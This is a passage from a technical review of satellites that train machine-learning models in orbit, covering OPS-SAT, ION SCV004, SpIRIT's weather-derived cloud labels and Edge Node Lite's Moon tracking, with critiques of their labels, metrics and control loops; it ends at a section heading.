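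Learned fault detection is easier to justify for faults that no simple threshold catches. *Machine Learning-based vs Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) describes a system for the Astrone KI spacecraft, designed to look for sensor signals that behave abnormally while staying within their permitted range. Conventional threshold checks run alongside it and serve as the fallback. OrbitAI did not test this kind of fault, because its danger condition was itself defined by a threshold.

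An easy task was still a sensible choice for a first trial. The team could readily compute the correct answer for every reading and so tell whether the learning worked, and the likely cause of a failure would have been the software rather than an ambiguous task. OrbitAI is good evidence that a CubeSat can run the whole loop of reading, labelling and updating in orbit, though it gives little reason to think that a satellite needs a learned model to protect its camera.

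### When nobody checks the labels

A learner that takes its labels from a sensor inherits that sensor's errors, and OPS-SAT's light sensors were inaccurate. Kubicka reports that the photodiodes' pre-launch calibration assumed a theoretical maximum of sunlight and needed significant adjustment in flight before the readings gave useful angles. The team first corrected the readings against the fine sun sensor, then found that its calibration was unreliable too, so for a while they had no trustworthy reference on board.

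An invented example shows how this can affect labels. Suppose that full sunlight produces only 80% of the current that the calibration assumes. The software then computes an angle of 60 degrees when the true angle is about 51, so it labels true angles between 51 and 60 degrees "safe". If all directions are equally likely, that mislabels a quarter of the dangerous positions. A model that learned these labels perfectly would score 100% against them, so an operator who watched only the score would see nothing wrong. If the photodiode darkened with age, the software would label more dangerous positions "safe", and the model would learn those errors too.

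Isolated errors do the most damage early in learning. In the worked example, suppose the reading (2, 1) comes a second time and a glitch labels it "safe". The weights change to −0.04 and −0.25, and the score for that reading falls from 0.04 to −0.33, which undoes what was learned from the first reading. After thousands of readings, the variances would be small, so a single false label would hardly change the weights.

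The same stiffness makes the model slow to follow a real change, because AROW's variances can only shrink. With one input of size 1 and the settings used above, a given error moves the weight about 170 times less after 1,000 updates than it did at the start. If the team recalibrates the sensor at that point, the model keeps using the old relationship for a long time. Engineers can reset the variances or stop them from falling below some minimum, but then bad labels again affect the model more. The right balance depends on whether bad labels or real changes are more common, which the program cannot compute from the readings alone.

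The problem remains even with a more sophisticated source of labels. Park and D'Amico (2023) trained a network to estimate the position and orientation of another spacecraft from camera images, and updated it with each incoming image. Their labels came from a Kalman filter, a program that combines successive measurements with a model of the motion. But the filter's measurements came from the same network, so a consistent error in the network could enter the labels and be reinforced by training. They relied on thorough training on the ground to keep the filter accurate from the start. The network improved in their tests, which used laboratory images rather than images from a flight.

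The labels can be checked against something the learner cannot influence. A satellite that knows its orbit and attitude can calculate where the Sun should be and compare that with the labels. Operators can also download a sample of the readings and their labels. A hundred readings of six values would take about two seconds to send over the backup radio, so a person could inspect some at every pass and order the satellite to restore the previous weights if the labels looked wrong. On SpIRIT, Joukhadar and colleagues involved people more directly by sending the labels up from Earth and comparing the model's outputs on the same images before and after the update.

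### SaaSyML, training as a shared service

OrbitAI's code was hard for others to reuse. Guzman and colleagues note that its data feeds were fixed in the program and its choice of learning methods was somewhat restricted. The group, which included Labrèche, built a general version called SaaSyML, for "software as a service for machine learning". ESA's contract record, *SAASY ML* (2022), lists a budget of 50,000 euros.

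SaaSyML was an app that other experimenters' apps on the satellite could call. An app first subscribed to a feed of sensor or housekeeping data. If the training needed labels, the experimenter supplied a small plug-in to compute them, for example with the 1.0472 rule. The app then called SaaSyML to train a model, and later sent it new data to get predictions. The underlying library gave access to more than 100 training algorithms, according to the project's page, *SaaSyML*.

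Unlike an AROW learner, SaaSyML kept its training records in an onboard database. Its memory use was therefore not fixed, as it is in one-at-a-time learning, but an experimenter could correct a faulty labelling rule and retrain on the same records. This was probably the better choice on a processor with as much memory as OPS-SAT's.

The team tested the service on the ground in October and November 2022, using OPS-SAT's engineering model. They simulated ten users with ten simultaneous requests, and each feed delivered five parameters. The tests ran the full process of collecting data, training and predicting with six classification algorithms. The team varied the number of parallel copies of the data-handling component from one to ten and concluded that the app could serve more users without using more of the computer's resources. The sunlight task ran separately, on a local computer.

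ESA's summary from November 2022 lists deployment in orbit as the next step. The following year, Gardill and colleagues described SaaSyML as a service that several experimenters could use on board at once, but neither they nor the project's page reported a result from orbit. The satellite has been gone since 2024, and SaaSyML's demonstrated results come only from ground tests. OrbitAI remains the OPS-SAT experiment with a reported score for a model trained in flight.

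## Can operators correct a model in orbit without downloading its images?

Correcting an image classifier takes images, a correct label for each one, and a computer to adjust the weights. A satellite's images start in orbit, but most of the information people need to label them is on Earth. To retrain on the ground, engineers download images and upload new weights. If the satellite does the training, they need to upload only labels, but someone on Earth has to label photographs that nobody there has seen. The team behind SpIRIT, the University of Melbourne's nanosatellite, did this mostly by looking up the weather at the time and place of each photograph.

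### What has to travel

Ortiz del Castillo, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Challenges of the Space Environment for Onboard Artificial Intelligence*, describe SpIRIT's links with the ground. One UHF station could send and receive during four windows a day of about ten minutes each, and a faster S-band station could only receive. The daily allowance of about 1 MB down and 100 KB up gives these transmission times:

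| What travels | Size | Days of allowance |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 images in the experiment, down | about 830 MB | about 830 |
| Thumbnails of 27 images, down | about 13.5 MB | about 14 |
| The whole network, up | about 10 MB | about 100 |
| Its last layer, up | about 4 KB | 0.04 |
| Ten labels, up | under 1 KB | under 0.01 |

The network sizes assume four bytes per weight and a last layer with 1,024 inputs, as in the standard version of SpIRIT's network, MobileNetV3Small. Downloading all the images would have taken longer than the 25 months the satellite operated.

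The thumbnails in the learning experiment took about 500 KB each, but they could have been smaller. SpIRIT compressed its pictures with JPEG XL, which puts a coarse version of the picture at the start of the file, so operators can stop a download once they have seen enough. Early in the mission, the team judged its photographs from 2 KB previews.

### Retraining on the ground

*In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery* (Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier project in which the team had a better link and downloaded images. They used a carrier craft that the company D-Orbit launched in June 2021 to release small satellites. They had trained their network on Sentinel-2 images to classify pixels as land, water or cloud. The carrier's webcam-like camera had a resolution of about 1 km, compared with 10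 m for Sentinel-2, and the network produced mostly random noise on that camera's images. Matching the two cameras' colours did not help, and neither did retraining on Sentinel-2 images shrunk to the coarser resolution.

The operators then downloaded four of the camera's photographs. The team outlined the land, water and cloud by hand, cut the photographs into 5,048 overlapping tiles, and retrained the networks on three photographs at a time, testing them on the fourth. The retrained networks did about as well on this camera's images as the originals had done on Sentinel-2 images. Uploaded packets had to stay under 500 KB, so the team chose a network of about 540 KB over alternatives of 8.3 and 15 MB, and compressed it before sending. On board, the retrained network mapped the water in an unseen photograph well, apart from wrongly marking some water in a corner darkened by the lens.

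This method lets people see the images they are labelling and test the exact weights that the spacecraft will use. However, it requires downloading the images, and SpIRIT would have needed about four weeks to download four.

Large models in orbit are also still usually trained on the ground. NASA reports that an Australian team uploaded a compressed version of Prithvi, a general-purpose model for Earth observation, to the Kanyini satellite and to the IMAGIN-e payload on the International Space Station. IMAGIN-e could not have supplied good images for correcting the model. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) reports that the payload's colour camera was out of focus and that a power fault had disabled its other imager.

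### Training on board from prepared data

In *Fast model inference and training on-board of Satellites* (2023), Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues moved the training into orbit but used data from the ground. They ran it on another D-Orbit carrier, ION SCV004, which launched in January 2022, and uploaded their code that autumn. A network called RaVAEn, trained on Earth and then frozen, compressed each small Sentinel-2 tile into 128 numbers. The satellite used these numbers to train a classifier that separates cloudy tiles from clear ones. The classifier had only 129 weights, one for each number plus a constant.

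The training set had 1,305 labelled tiles. One pass through it took 0.091 seconds, and the whole process, including the compression and ten passes, took about 1.5 seconds. On other tiles from the same collection, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.956.

The experiment shows that a small satellite has enough computing power for this kind of training, which involved only 129 weights. It did not test whether a satellite can adapt to its own camera, because every picture and label came from an existing data set. Růžička and colleagues treat cloud detection as a demonstration. They suggest that a satellite might get reliable labels in flight when its instrument carries a calibration sample, when it passes over a place whose condition is known, or when another satellite with better instruments supplies them.

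### Who trained a model in space first?

ION SCV004 attracted the broadest claims. The University of Oxford's *Researchers successfully train a machine learning model in outer space* describes it as the first such training anywhere, and ESA Φ-lab's *World breakthrough in onboard AI model training presented by Φ-lab at IGARSS* also calls it a world first. But OrbitAI had already trained classifiers on ESA's own OPS-SAT. These trials differ in what they trained and where the data came from:

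| Spacecraft and date | What it trained in orbit | Data | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS-SAT, by 2022 | Small fault-detection classifiers | Its own sensor readings | Computed from sensor values |
| ION SCV004, from autumn 2022 | Cloud classifier with 129 weights | Prepared Sentinel-2 tiles | Prepared on Earth |
| Edge Node Lite, August 2025 | Network that finds the Moon | Its own thermal images | Sent up from Earth |
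| Starcloud-1, December 2025 | Small language model | Text | None needed, since the model predicts the next piece of text |
| SpIRIT, probably late 2025 | Last layer of a cloud detector | Its own photographs | Sent up from Earth, mostly from weather data |

Lupu and colleagues credit OPS-SAT with the first retraining on live flight data. For Edge Node Lite they claim only the first training on a graphics processor aboard a free-flying spacecraft, and they acknowledge earlier training on other chips. SpIRIT's computer also had a graphics processor, but its update seems to have come some months later. In their abstract, Růžička and colleagues claim the first training on board a satellite, but later in the paper they claim only the first few-shot training (training from few examples) on board, which is easier to defend.

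Starcloud claims that its spacecraft was the first to train a language model, using an onboard H100 chip. The model was nanoGPT, a small open-source program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. The training took far more computation than the other examples but used no data from the satellite's sensors, so it is evidence about orbital data centres rather than about correcting a model in flight.

Joukhadar and colleagues claim that their work on SpIRIT is the first reported case of a model adapting to newly acquired flight data without a routine download of training images or an upload of new weights. OrbitAI had also learned from new data without sending images or weights, but only because it used sensor readings. The claim seems to hold for photographs.

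### Labels from the weather

SpIRIT's team called its method Telemetry-First In-orbit Fine-Tuning. The satellite first ran its original cloud detector on 128 photographs taken between about 80 degrees south and 80 degrees north. Operational constraints limited each run to 20 images, so this took seven runs over several weeks. For each image, the satellite sent down the time, the location of the image centre and the detector's logit, which is its raw score before conversion to a probability.

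On the ground, software looked up the cloud cover in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It took 36 values, c₁ to c₃₆, each a percentage, from a 6 by 6 grid reaching one degree of latitude and longitude to each side of the image centre. Their mean and spread are

μ = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₃₆) / 36

σ = √{[(c₁ − μ)² + (c₂ − μ)² + … + (c₃₆ − μ)²] / 36}.

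An image counted as cloudy if μ was above 20, to match the original training data, where a tile was cloudy if more than 20% of its pixels were. If σ was below 20 percentage points, as in one image with a μ of 99.75 and a σ of 0.76, the software assigned the label. If σ was 20 or more, as in a patchy scene with a μ of 42.67 and a σ of 35.39, the satellite sent a thumbnail and a person decided. People labelled 27 of the 128 images, and the software labelled the other 101 from weather data. In 2024, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues had already described the plan to infer labels from time and position, under the name Ground Truth Factory.

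This is a clever use of a few bytes, but the spread measures how patchy the cloud is, not how close it is to the 20% limit. An even haze with a mean of 19 is therefore labelled clear and one with a mean of 21 cloudy, both without human review.

The grid also covers a much smaller area than the photographs. The camera's field of view is 62 by 49 degrees, so a photograph taken straight down from 550 km covers roughly 660 by 500 km. The grid covers about 220 by 220 km at the equator, or 15% of that area, and it narrows towards the poles. Unless the software cropped the photographs, a label could be right about the middle of one and wrong about the rest. The human reviews cannot show how often this happened, because people saw only the cases with patchy weather.

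### Choosing ten images

The team next recalibrated the original detector with Platt scaling, which turns a logit ℓ into a probability using two fitted numbers, T and B:

p_cal = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ − B) / T)).

The team fitted the two Platt scaling parameters, T and B, on 58 labelled images, checked them on 35 others, and set the decision threshold at 0.685. This raised the F1 score on the full image set from 0.296 to 0.596, though labelling every image "cloudy" would have scored at least 0.8. Platt scaling doesn't change how the model ranks the images, so the AUC stayed at 0.555, barely better than chance, and the team had to change the model's weights to improve the ranking.

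A training run could use only ten images. To pick them, the team divided μ by 100 to get a weather score w between 0 and 1, and ranked all 128 images by how far the detector and the weather disagreed:

δ = |p_cal − w|.

The ten largest disagreements were all clear images that the calibrated detector classified as cloudy. Their averages were 0.712 for p_cal and 0.052 for w.

This was close to inevitable because 17 of the 20 calibrated scores in the later test set lay within 0.02 of the threshold, so p_cal was about 0.7 for almost every image. If it were exactly 0.7 throughout, every image with a clear weather score (w up to 0.2) would have a δ of at least 0.5, and every cloudy one would have less. The formula would then fill all ten places with clear images, however well the detector handled clouds. Yet the detector's main fault was missing clouds. At its default threshold, it raised only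 four false alarms on clear images, two of them in the later test set, so it had classified at least eight of the ten training images correctly before the recalibration turned them into errors.

Choosing images by the model's own scores carries a more general risk. *Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "self-blinding loop", in which a faulty filter discards the images that would reveal its fault. In its proposed design, which has not flown, the satellite always keeps some images chosen without the model. An updated model runs without authority until it has passed tests on protected data, and the old version stays ready to be restored. SpIRIT met part of this standard, because every image got a label whatever the detector's output and the detector controlled nothing. But a random or balanced choice of ten images would have included some clouds.

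### Fifty small steps

The satellite received the ten labels and retrained only the network's last layer. The frozen part of the network turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x), called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

ℓ = v · f(x) + b and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−ℓ)),

where v is the list of weights and p is the probability of cloud. The satellite processed one image at a time and went through the set five times, making 50 updates in all. It used a common optimiser, AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.001.

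Because every layer before the last was frozen, the team could have downloaded the images' features and trained the last layer on the ground. The features of one image would take about 4 KB, so those of all 128 would fit into about half a day's downlink. Engineers could then have tested many choices of training images against the labels they already had, and sent up 4 KB of new weights. SpIRIT's method saves a lot of downlink compared with downloading photographs, but very little compared with downloading features. Training on board would have a clearer advantage if the update also changed earlier layers, where the intermediate data are larger.

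### The test on 20 images

After the update, the team planned to run the new model on the 118 images it had not trained on and compare its outputs with the old model's. This design is sound because both models are tested on the same images, so easier images cannot explain a difference. The team recovered results for only 20 images, 17 cloudy and 3 clear. Sixteen of the labels came from weather data, and people labeled the other four.

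The first three rows below give the published results, with 95% bootstrap intervals in brackets. For each interval, the team drew 17 cloudy and 3 clear images at random from the same 20, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score, repeating this process 5,000 times. The last two rows are simple comparisons calculated from the same counts.

| Model | F1 | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Clouds found, of 17 | Clear images recognised, of 3 |
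|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.100 (0.000–0.286) | 0.284 (0.000–0.765) | 0.196 | 1 | 1 |
| Original, recalibrated | 0.538 (0.273–0.733) | 0.284 (0.000–0.765) | 0.373 | 7 | 1 |
| Updated | 0.971 (0.919–1.000) | 0.794 (0.412–1.000) | 0.833 | 17 | 2 |
| Always "cloudy" | 0.919 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 17 | 0 |
| Original with every answer reversed | 0.941 | 0.716 | 0.804 | 16 | 2 |

The update raised F1 from 0.100 to 0.971, but a program that labels every image "cloudy" gets 0.919. The updated model beats that program only by recognising two clear images. Reversing all the original detector's answers would have done almost as well as the update.

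The narrow interval around 0.971 is misleading too. The updated model missed no clouds, so its F1 in any redraw depends only on how many of the three clear images drawn are copies of the one it misclassified. F1 can range from 0.919, if all three are, to 1.000, if none are, and the published interval spans that whole range. Joukhadar and colleagues also varied the decision threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and found that F1 stayed above 0.90 up to 0.97, but the program that always answers "cloudy" scores 0.919 at every threshold.

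The AUC is a fairer measure, but it depends just as heavily on the three clear images, which form 51 pairs with the 17 cloudy ones. The two clear images that the updated model recognised rank below every cloudy image, which gives 34 correct pairs. The third adds about 6.5, for a total of 40.5 out of 51, or 0.794.

The original model's 0.284 on these 20 images is also well below its 0.555 on the full set. This is probably due to chance, since the sample has so few clear images, and it makes the gain look larger. Measured from 0.555, the improvement would be 0.24 instead of 0.51. The two models' intervals overlap, but both models were tested on the same images, so an interval for the difference between them would be more informative. Joukhadar and colleagues do not give one.

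There is still some evidence of skill. A program that called two of the 20 images clear at random would pick two of the three truly clear ones only about once in 63 tries. But two correct answers out of three are compatible with a true specificity from about 9% to 99%. One of the three clear images also appears to have had a weather score of 0.198, just below the limit of 0.2. If its label came from the weather data, a slightly cloudier reading would have turned a correct answer into a missed cloud and lowered the balanced accuracy from 0.83 to 0.72.

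The published tables also conflict in places. The scores for the full set of 128 images match the counts for only 98, with 30 cloudy images missing. The scores also imply that the recalibrated detector called eight clear images cloudy, but the ten training images and two of the test images already account for twelve such errors. These discrepancies do not affect the results on the 20 images, but they make the comparison with the full set less certain.

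### Why did "clear" labels raise the cloud scores?

The update taught the model from ten examples, all labelled "clear", and it came back finding clouds. One would expect the opposite. For an image with label y (1 for cloudy, 0 for clear) and a learning rate η, the simplest form of training changes the last layer like this:

v becomes v − η(p − y)f(x)

b becomes b − η(p − y).

When every y is 0, p − y is always positive, so the constant b falls at every step. The logit of any other image, with features f′, changes by −ηp(f · f′ + 1). The features in this kind of network are mostly positive or close to zero, so f · f′ is normally positive. Every score should therefore fall, including the scores of clouds, and the model should have missed more clouds rather than fewer.

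Instead, the number of missed clouds fell from 16 to 0. The predicted probability of cloud rose from 0.456 to 1.000 for one cloudy image, but a clear image also ended at 1.000. Joukhadar and colleagues describe the ten images as a targeted correction of the cases where the model's output differed most from the labels, but they do not explain why the cloud scores rose.

The optimiser could be responsible. AdamW rescales each weight's steps, so the weight on a feature with a tiny value can change as fast as the weight on a feature with a large one. In an invented network with two features, clear images have the values (1, −0.1) and a cloudy image has (0.5, 3). Training on clear images alone pushes the first weight and the constant down and the second weight up. With AdamW, each might move by about 0.05 over 50 steps. The clear images' logit then changes by −0.05 − 0.005 − 0.05 = −0.105, and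 the cloudy image's by −0.025 + 0.15 − 0.05 = +0.075. Both changes are in the right direction, although the training included no cloudy images. With the simple rule above, the cloudy image's logit would have fallen.

The size of the change is harder to explain this way. For the output to go from 0.456 to 1.000, rounded to three decimals, its logit has to rise by at least 7.8. If each weight moves by only about 0.05, hundreds of features have to shift the logit in the same direction.

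Another possibility is that the frozen part of the network changed. Networks of this type contain normalisation layers that keep running averages of the data passing through them. If the training software leaves these layers in training mode, the averages shift towards the new images even though the weights stay fixed. This could have adapted the detector to SpIRIT's camera regardless of the labels, but it would contradict the team's statement that only the last layer changed.

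Most scores would also rise if two programs used opposite label codes, with 1 meaning clear in one and cloudy in the other. But one clear image's score fell from 0.552 to 0.324, which fits this explanation poorly.

The team could test this on Earth by repeating the update on a copy of the original model, once with the ten clear labels, once with mixed labels, and once with the normalisation layers locked. It would need images from the same camera, which it may have, since the University of Melbourne's *A 690-million-kilometre journey through space ends for Australia’s SpIRIT mission* reports that the satellite sent down more than 400 images in its lifetime. Until then, the flight shows that a satellite can carry out the whole procedure, from telemetry to labels to new weights, but not that the labels caused the improvement.

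### How the campaign ended

The team had planned this update as the first of several rounds of fine-tuning. Shortly after the team received the first 20 results, the spacecraft developed faults with no reported connection to the learning experiment. The university dates the first anomalies to early January 2026. Contact became intermittent, the operators lost reliable access to the onboard computer, and they eventually concluded they were unlikely to restore dependable communication.

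Five more runs would have covered the remaining 98 images, 20 of them clear, and raised the number of clear test images from 3 to 23. That would have been enough to tell a real cloud detector from a program that labels nearly every image cloudy. The full-resolution training images stayed on the satellite, which the university expected to burn up in the atmosphere around August 2026.

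## What happens when a model trained in orbit points the satellite?

On Edge Node Lite, a network trained in orbit found the Moon in thermal images, and the satellite turned to follow it. The network's mistakes could therefore affect where the satellite pointed, unlike those of SpIRIT's cloud detector, which controlled nothing. The team ran 12 experiments in about a year, including seven attempts to track the Moon between November 2025 and January 2026. The first five failed, and the last two kept the Moon near the centre of the picture.

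### A small network that imitates a large one

The network's task was segmentation, which here meant labelling each pixel of an image as Moon or background. The team chose a version of Fast-SCNN, a design for small computers, with about 1.5 million weights. A network of this size could memorise a few dozen pictures if it were trained on them from scratch, so the team pretrained it on the ground by distillation. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the internal outputs of a larger "teacher".

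The teacher was DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It divides a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into 384 numbers, its features. The student produces 384 features for every block of 8 by 8 pixels, so the program enlarges the teacher's grid to match and then computes the loss

L = ‖z_student − enlarged(z_teacher)‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of features. If the teacher's first two features for a block are 0.9 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.5 and 0.3, they add 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 to the loss. Training changes the student's weights to reduce this total and leaves the teacher's weights alone. The team did this with ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million photographs. Nobody had to label anything for it, because the teacher's features served as the correct answers. Since photographs have three colour channels and thermal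 images only one, the team then averaged the weights of the student's first layer over the three colours.

The flight does not show how much distillation helped, because the team trained only the distilled network in orbit. The best evidence comes from ground tests in *Vision-Based Detection of Uncooperative Targets and Components on Small Satellites* (Grauer, Lupu and colleagues, 2024), which scored networks from 0 to 1 on how well they outlined the parts of a spacecraft. When the networks were trained on an eighth of a varied collection of 3,117 images, distillation raised the score from 0.537 to 0.636. When they were trained on an eighth of 301 laboratory photographs of a single spacecraft, or about 38 pictures, it raised the score only from 0.933 to 0.947. The Moon pictures are more like the laboratory set, since there are few of them and they all show one object, so the benefit in orbit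 was probably small.

### Training on 40 pictures of the Moon

The team picked 40 of the satellite's pictures of the Moon, covering different phases and including some overexposed frames. People on the ground marked the Moon in each one and sent the labels up on 30 July 2025. On 8 August, the payload's Jetson computer went through the training pictures 30 times, stopped, and then went through them 30 more times, starting from the saved weights. Both rounds ran while the satellite was in the Earth's shadow. They took about 13 minutes in total and warmed the graphics processor by only 1 to 4 degrees Celsius.

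The team used 75% of the pictures for training, 5% for validation (checking progress during training) and 20% for testing, which for 40 pictures means 30, two and eight. The computer processed two pictures at a time, so 60 passes through the training pictures took about 900 updates, compared with 50 on SpIRIT.

Lupu and colleagues report a final score above 0.9, measured as mean intersection over union. For one class, intersection over union (IoU) compares the area that the network marked with the area that a person marked:

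IoU = area marked by both / area marked by at least one.

Suppose the network marks 500 pixels as Moon, the person marked 550, and 480 pixels are in both areas. Together the two areas cover 500 + 550 − 480 = 570 pixels, so the IoU is 480/570, or 0.84. The mean IoU is the average over all classes.

The team's ground tests counted the background as one of the classes. If the average here did too, it overstates how well the network finds the Moon. Grauer and colleagues planned for a camera that resolves 156 metres per pixel from a height of 456 km, or about 0.02 degrees per pixel. At that scale the Moon, which is half a degree wide, would be about 26 pixels across and fill less than 0.2% of a 640 by 512 pixel frame. A network that never marked the Moon would get an IoU of 0 for the Moon and 0.998 for the background, a mean of about 0.5. Since the background's IoU is always close to 1, a mean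 of 0.9 would correspond to an IoU of about 0.8 for the Moon.

That is still good enough for pointing. If the network drew the full disc perfectly but placed it a little more than two pixels to one side, the IoU would fall to about 0.8, although two pixels are only 0.04 degrees. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, argue that a metric has to suit the purpose of the analysis, and give a medical example in which software gets a nearly perfect pixel score despite missing whole lesions. For steering, the distance between the network's centre of the Moon and the true centre would be more useful than the overlap.

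Eight test images also leave the score uncertain. El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation*, checked a standard formula for the 95% confidence interval of such an average,

mean ± 1.96 × σ / √n,

where σ is the spread of the scores from image to image and n is the number of images. In their brain scans, σ was about 0.03 for an easy task and 0.12 for a hard one. With eight images, those values give intervals of ±0.02 and ±0.08. Lupu and colleagues do not report the spread. The formula also assumes that the test images are a random sample of what the camera will see, whereas the team selected all 40 by hand. A run on 2 September applied the trained network to Moon images again and could have supplied a larger test, but the team published no accuracy for it.

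Lupu and colleagues also don't compare their model with a simpler method. In a thermal image the Moon is a warm spot on a cold sky, so a program might find it by selecting all pixels above some brightness. Carragher, Tyler and colleagues (2024), in *On-Orbit Detection, Identification, and Tracking of Geographic Targets*, developed an experiment for the same payload that finds lakes and islands by brightness thresholds and needs no training. In the laboratory, its outline of a lake cut into a metal plate matched the stored outline with a mean IoU of 0.954 over ten runs. A clean metal target is easier to outline than the Moon is to find in orbital images, where Lupu and colleagues report difficulties with streaks, overexposure and varying illumination. The team could find out on the ground whether thresholding works as well as their model by running it on the same eight test images.

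### What 172 KB of labels saved

The labels uploaded for the 40 pictures took up 172 KB, about 4 KB per picture. Uploading the network's weights instead would have taken 6.5 MB, 38 times as much.

This comparison leaves out the downlink. People could label the pictures only because the satellite had already sent them down, which its laser downlink made easier than on SpIRIT. The team could then have trained the network on the ground in less time and tested the exact weights before using them, but each new set of weights would have required about 6.3 MB of extra upload. Grauer and colleagues had described this alternative in 2024 and noted that the Edge Node mission required training on board. The experiment therefore shows that the method works on this hardware, but the team had not chosen it for a proven saving in resources.

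### From a picture to a turn

During a tracking run, the network marked the Moon's pixels in each new frame, and a program took the centre of the marked area as the Moon's position. The edge of that area varied from frame to frame, which made the position jitter, so the program passed the positions through a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements with a prediction of how something moves.

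The filter's state, the set of numbers it keeps up to date, was

x = [u, v, u̇, v̇].

Here u and v are the Moon's horizontal and vertical positions in the picture, in pixels, and u̇ and v̇ are its speeds in those directions, in pixels per second. The network supplies only the positions, and the filter works out the speeds from how successive positions change.

The filter alternates between two steps. It first predicts the new position by assuming that the speed has stayed the same:

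predicted u = old u + elapsed time × u̇.

When a measurement arrives, it moves the prediction part of the way towards it:

new u = predicted u + K × (measured u − predicted u).

The filter calculates the factor K, which lies between 0 and 1, from its own uncertainty and the expected noise of the measurements, so noisier measurements get less weight. Suppose the Moon was at u = 100 and moving at 5 pixels a second. The filter predicts that it will be at 110 two seconds later. If the network then finds it at 104 and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 107, and the filter also lowers its estimate of the speed.

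Another program converted the filtered position into a quaternion, four numbers that describe an orientation. The payload's microcontroller passed the quaternion as a command to the ADCS, which turned the satellite with its reaction wheels. The next picture showed the Moon in a new place, and the cycle repeated.

The filter's equations don't account for the satellite's turning. When the satellite turns left, the Moon moves right in the picture, and the filter treats this as the Moon's own motion and predicts that it will continue at the same speed. Lupu and colleagues consider this constant-speed assumption reasonable for slow turns. In a fast turn, the predicted position can move far ahead of the Moon's true position, and if the Moon leaves the frame, there is no measurement to correct the error. At 100 pixels a second, the predicted position would move 2,000 pixels in 20 seconds, in a picture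 only 640 pixels wide.

### Seven attempts

The errors in the following table are the distances in pixels between the point the software steered towards and the centre of the picture. The mean covers the first three minutes of each run, and the last column gives the range of horizontal positions in the last 30 seconds of that period. The corners of the picture are 410 pixels from its centre, so a larger error means the point was outside the picture.

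| Run | Settings or event | Mean error | Final error | Horizontal range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | Code crashed | – | – | – |
| 10 December 2025 | Kalman filter diverged | 167.8 | 197.2 | 117.6 |
| 6 January 2026 | Gain 2, four-frame buffer, 1 picture a second | 199.7 | 188.1 | 970.0 |
| 9 January 2026 | Gain 2, one-frame buffer, 1 picture a second | 579.8 | 2,356.6 | 4,444.1 |
| 10 January 2026 | Gain 1, 2 pictures a second, smoothed commands | 176.8 | 37.0 | 1,481.7 |
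| 26 January 2026 | Gain ½, 2 pictures a second, no smoothing | 7.4 | 4.0 | 34.1 |
| 30 January 2026 | Same as 26 January | 13.5 | 1.2 | 6.9 |

The code crashed in November and produced no tracking data. It ran in December, but the Kalman filter diverged, meaning that its estimate drifted from the true position and the measurements no longer corrected it. Lupu and colleagues do not give the cause. A safeguard restarted the filter whenever its calculated uncertainty exceeded a threshold. But in this type of filter, that uncertainty depends on the noise settings and how often measurements arrive, not on how far the measurements lie from the predictions. The safeguard would respond to a long gap without measurements, but it could miss a badly wrong estimate if the calculated uncertainty was small. Checking how far each measurement lies from the prediction is a more direct test for divergence.

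The team trained the network again on 15 December and used the new weights for all the January runs.

On 6 January the satellite swung from side to side past the Moon. One cause was the control gain, the number by which the software multiplies the Moon's offset before it commands a turn. The gain was 2, but it should have been 1 or less. If the Moon appeared 10 pixels left of centre, the software commanded a turn to a point 20 pixels left. After that turn, the Moon was 10 pixels right of centre, so the software commanded a turn to a point 20 pixels right, and so on.

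Old pictures made the swings worse. OpenCV, the software library that read the camera, kept a queue of four frames. At one picture a second, the network could be looking for the Moon in a picture several seconds old, taken before the latest turn. A simplified calculation shows how gain and delay interact. Assume that the satellite completes each turn before the next picture, and that e is the Moon's offset in pixels, with positive values to the left. Then

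next e = current e − gain × e in the picture used.

Starting from 10 pixels, the offsets develop like this:

| Picture | Gain 2, current picture | Gain 2, one picture late | Gain 1, one picture late | Gain ½, one picture late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | −30 | −10 | 0 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 50 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 5 | −10 | 70 | 10 | −1.25 |
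| 6 | 10 | −30 | 10 | 0 |

With a gain of 2, the swings never die out even when every picture is current, and a delay of one picture makes them grow. A gain of 1 would centre the Moon in a single correction if there were no delay, but with a delay of one picture the satellite swings back and forth indefinitely. A gain of ½ is slower but still centres the Moon despite the delay. The real satellite turns gradually, so the numbers would differ, but the January runs followed the same pattern.

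For the run of 9 January, the team cut the queue to one frame but had not yet corrected the gain, and the mean error rose to 580 pixels. The final error was 2,357 pixels. At the planned image scale, this corresponds to a point nearly 40 degrees from the camera's axis, although the camera's view extends only about 6 degrees to either side. An error this large was possible because the software in some early runs did not limit the filter's output to positions inside the picture.

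The next day the team set the gain to 1, doubled the picture rate and slowed the filter's predictions from ten a second to two, to match the camera. They also smoothed the commands over a four-second window. The final error was 37 pixels, but the steering point moved across 1,482 pixels in the last 30 seconds, so the error was probably measured as the point swung past near the centre. Smoothing reduces jitter but adds delay. A plain average over four seconds lags by about two, which would have restored much of the delay the team had just removed. Lupu and colleagues found the smoothing counterproductive and switched it off.

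On 26 January, with a gain of ½ and no smoothing, the mean error fell to 7.4 pixels, or about 0.14 degrees at the planned scale. The run on 30 January had a higher mean error, 13.5 pixels, probably because the Moon started further from the centre. But its error varied by only 3.5 pixels in the last 30 seconds, compared with 20.1 in the 26 January run.

### Was the network at fault?

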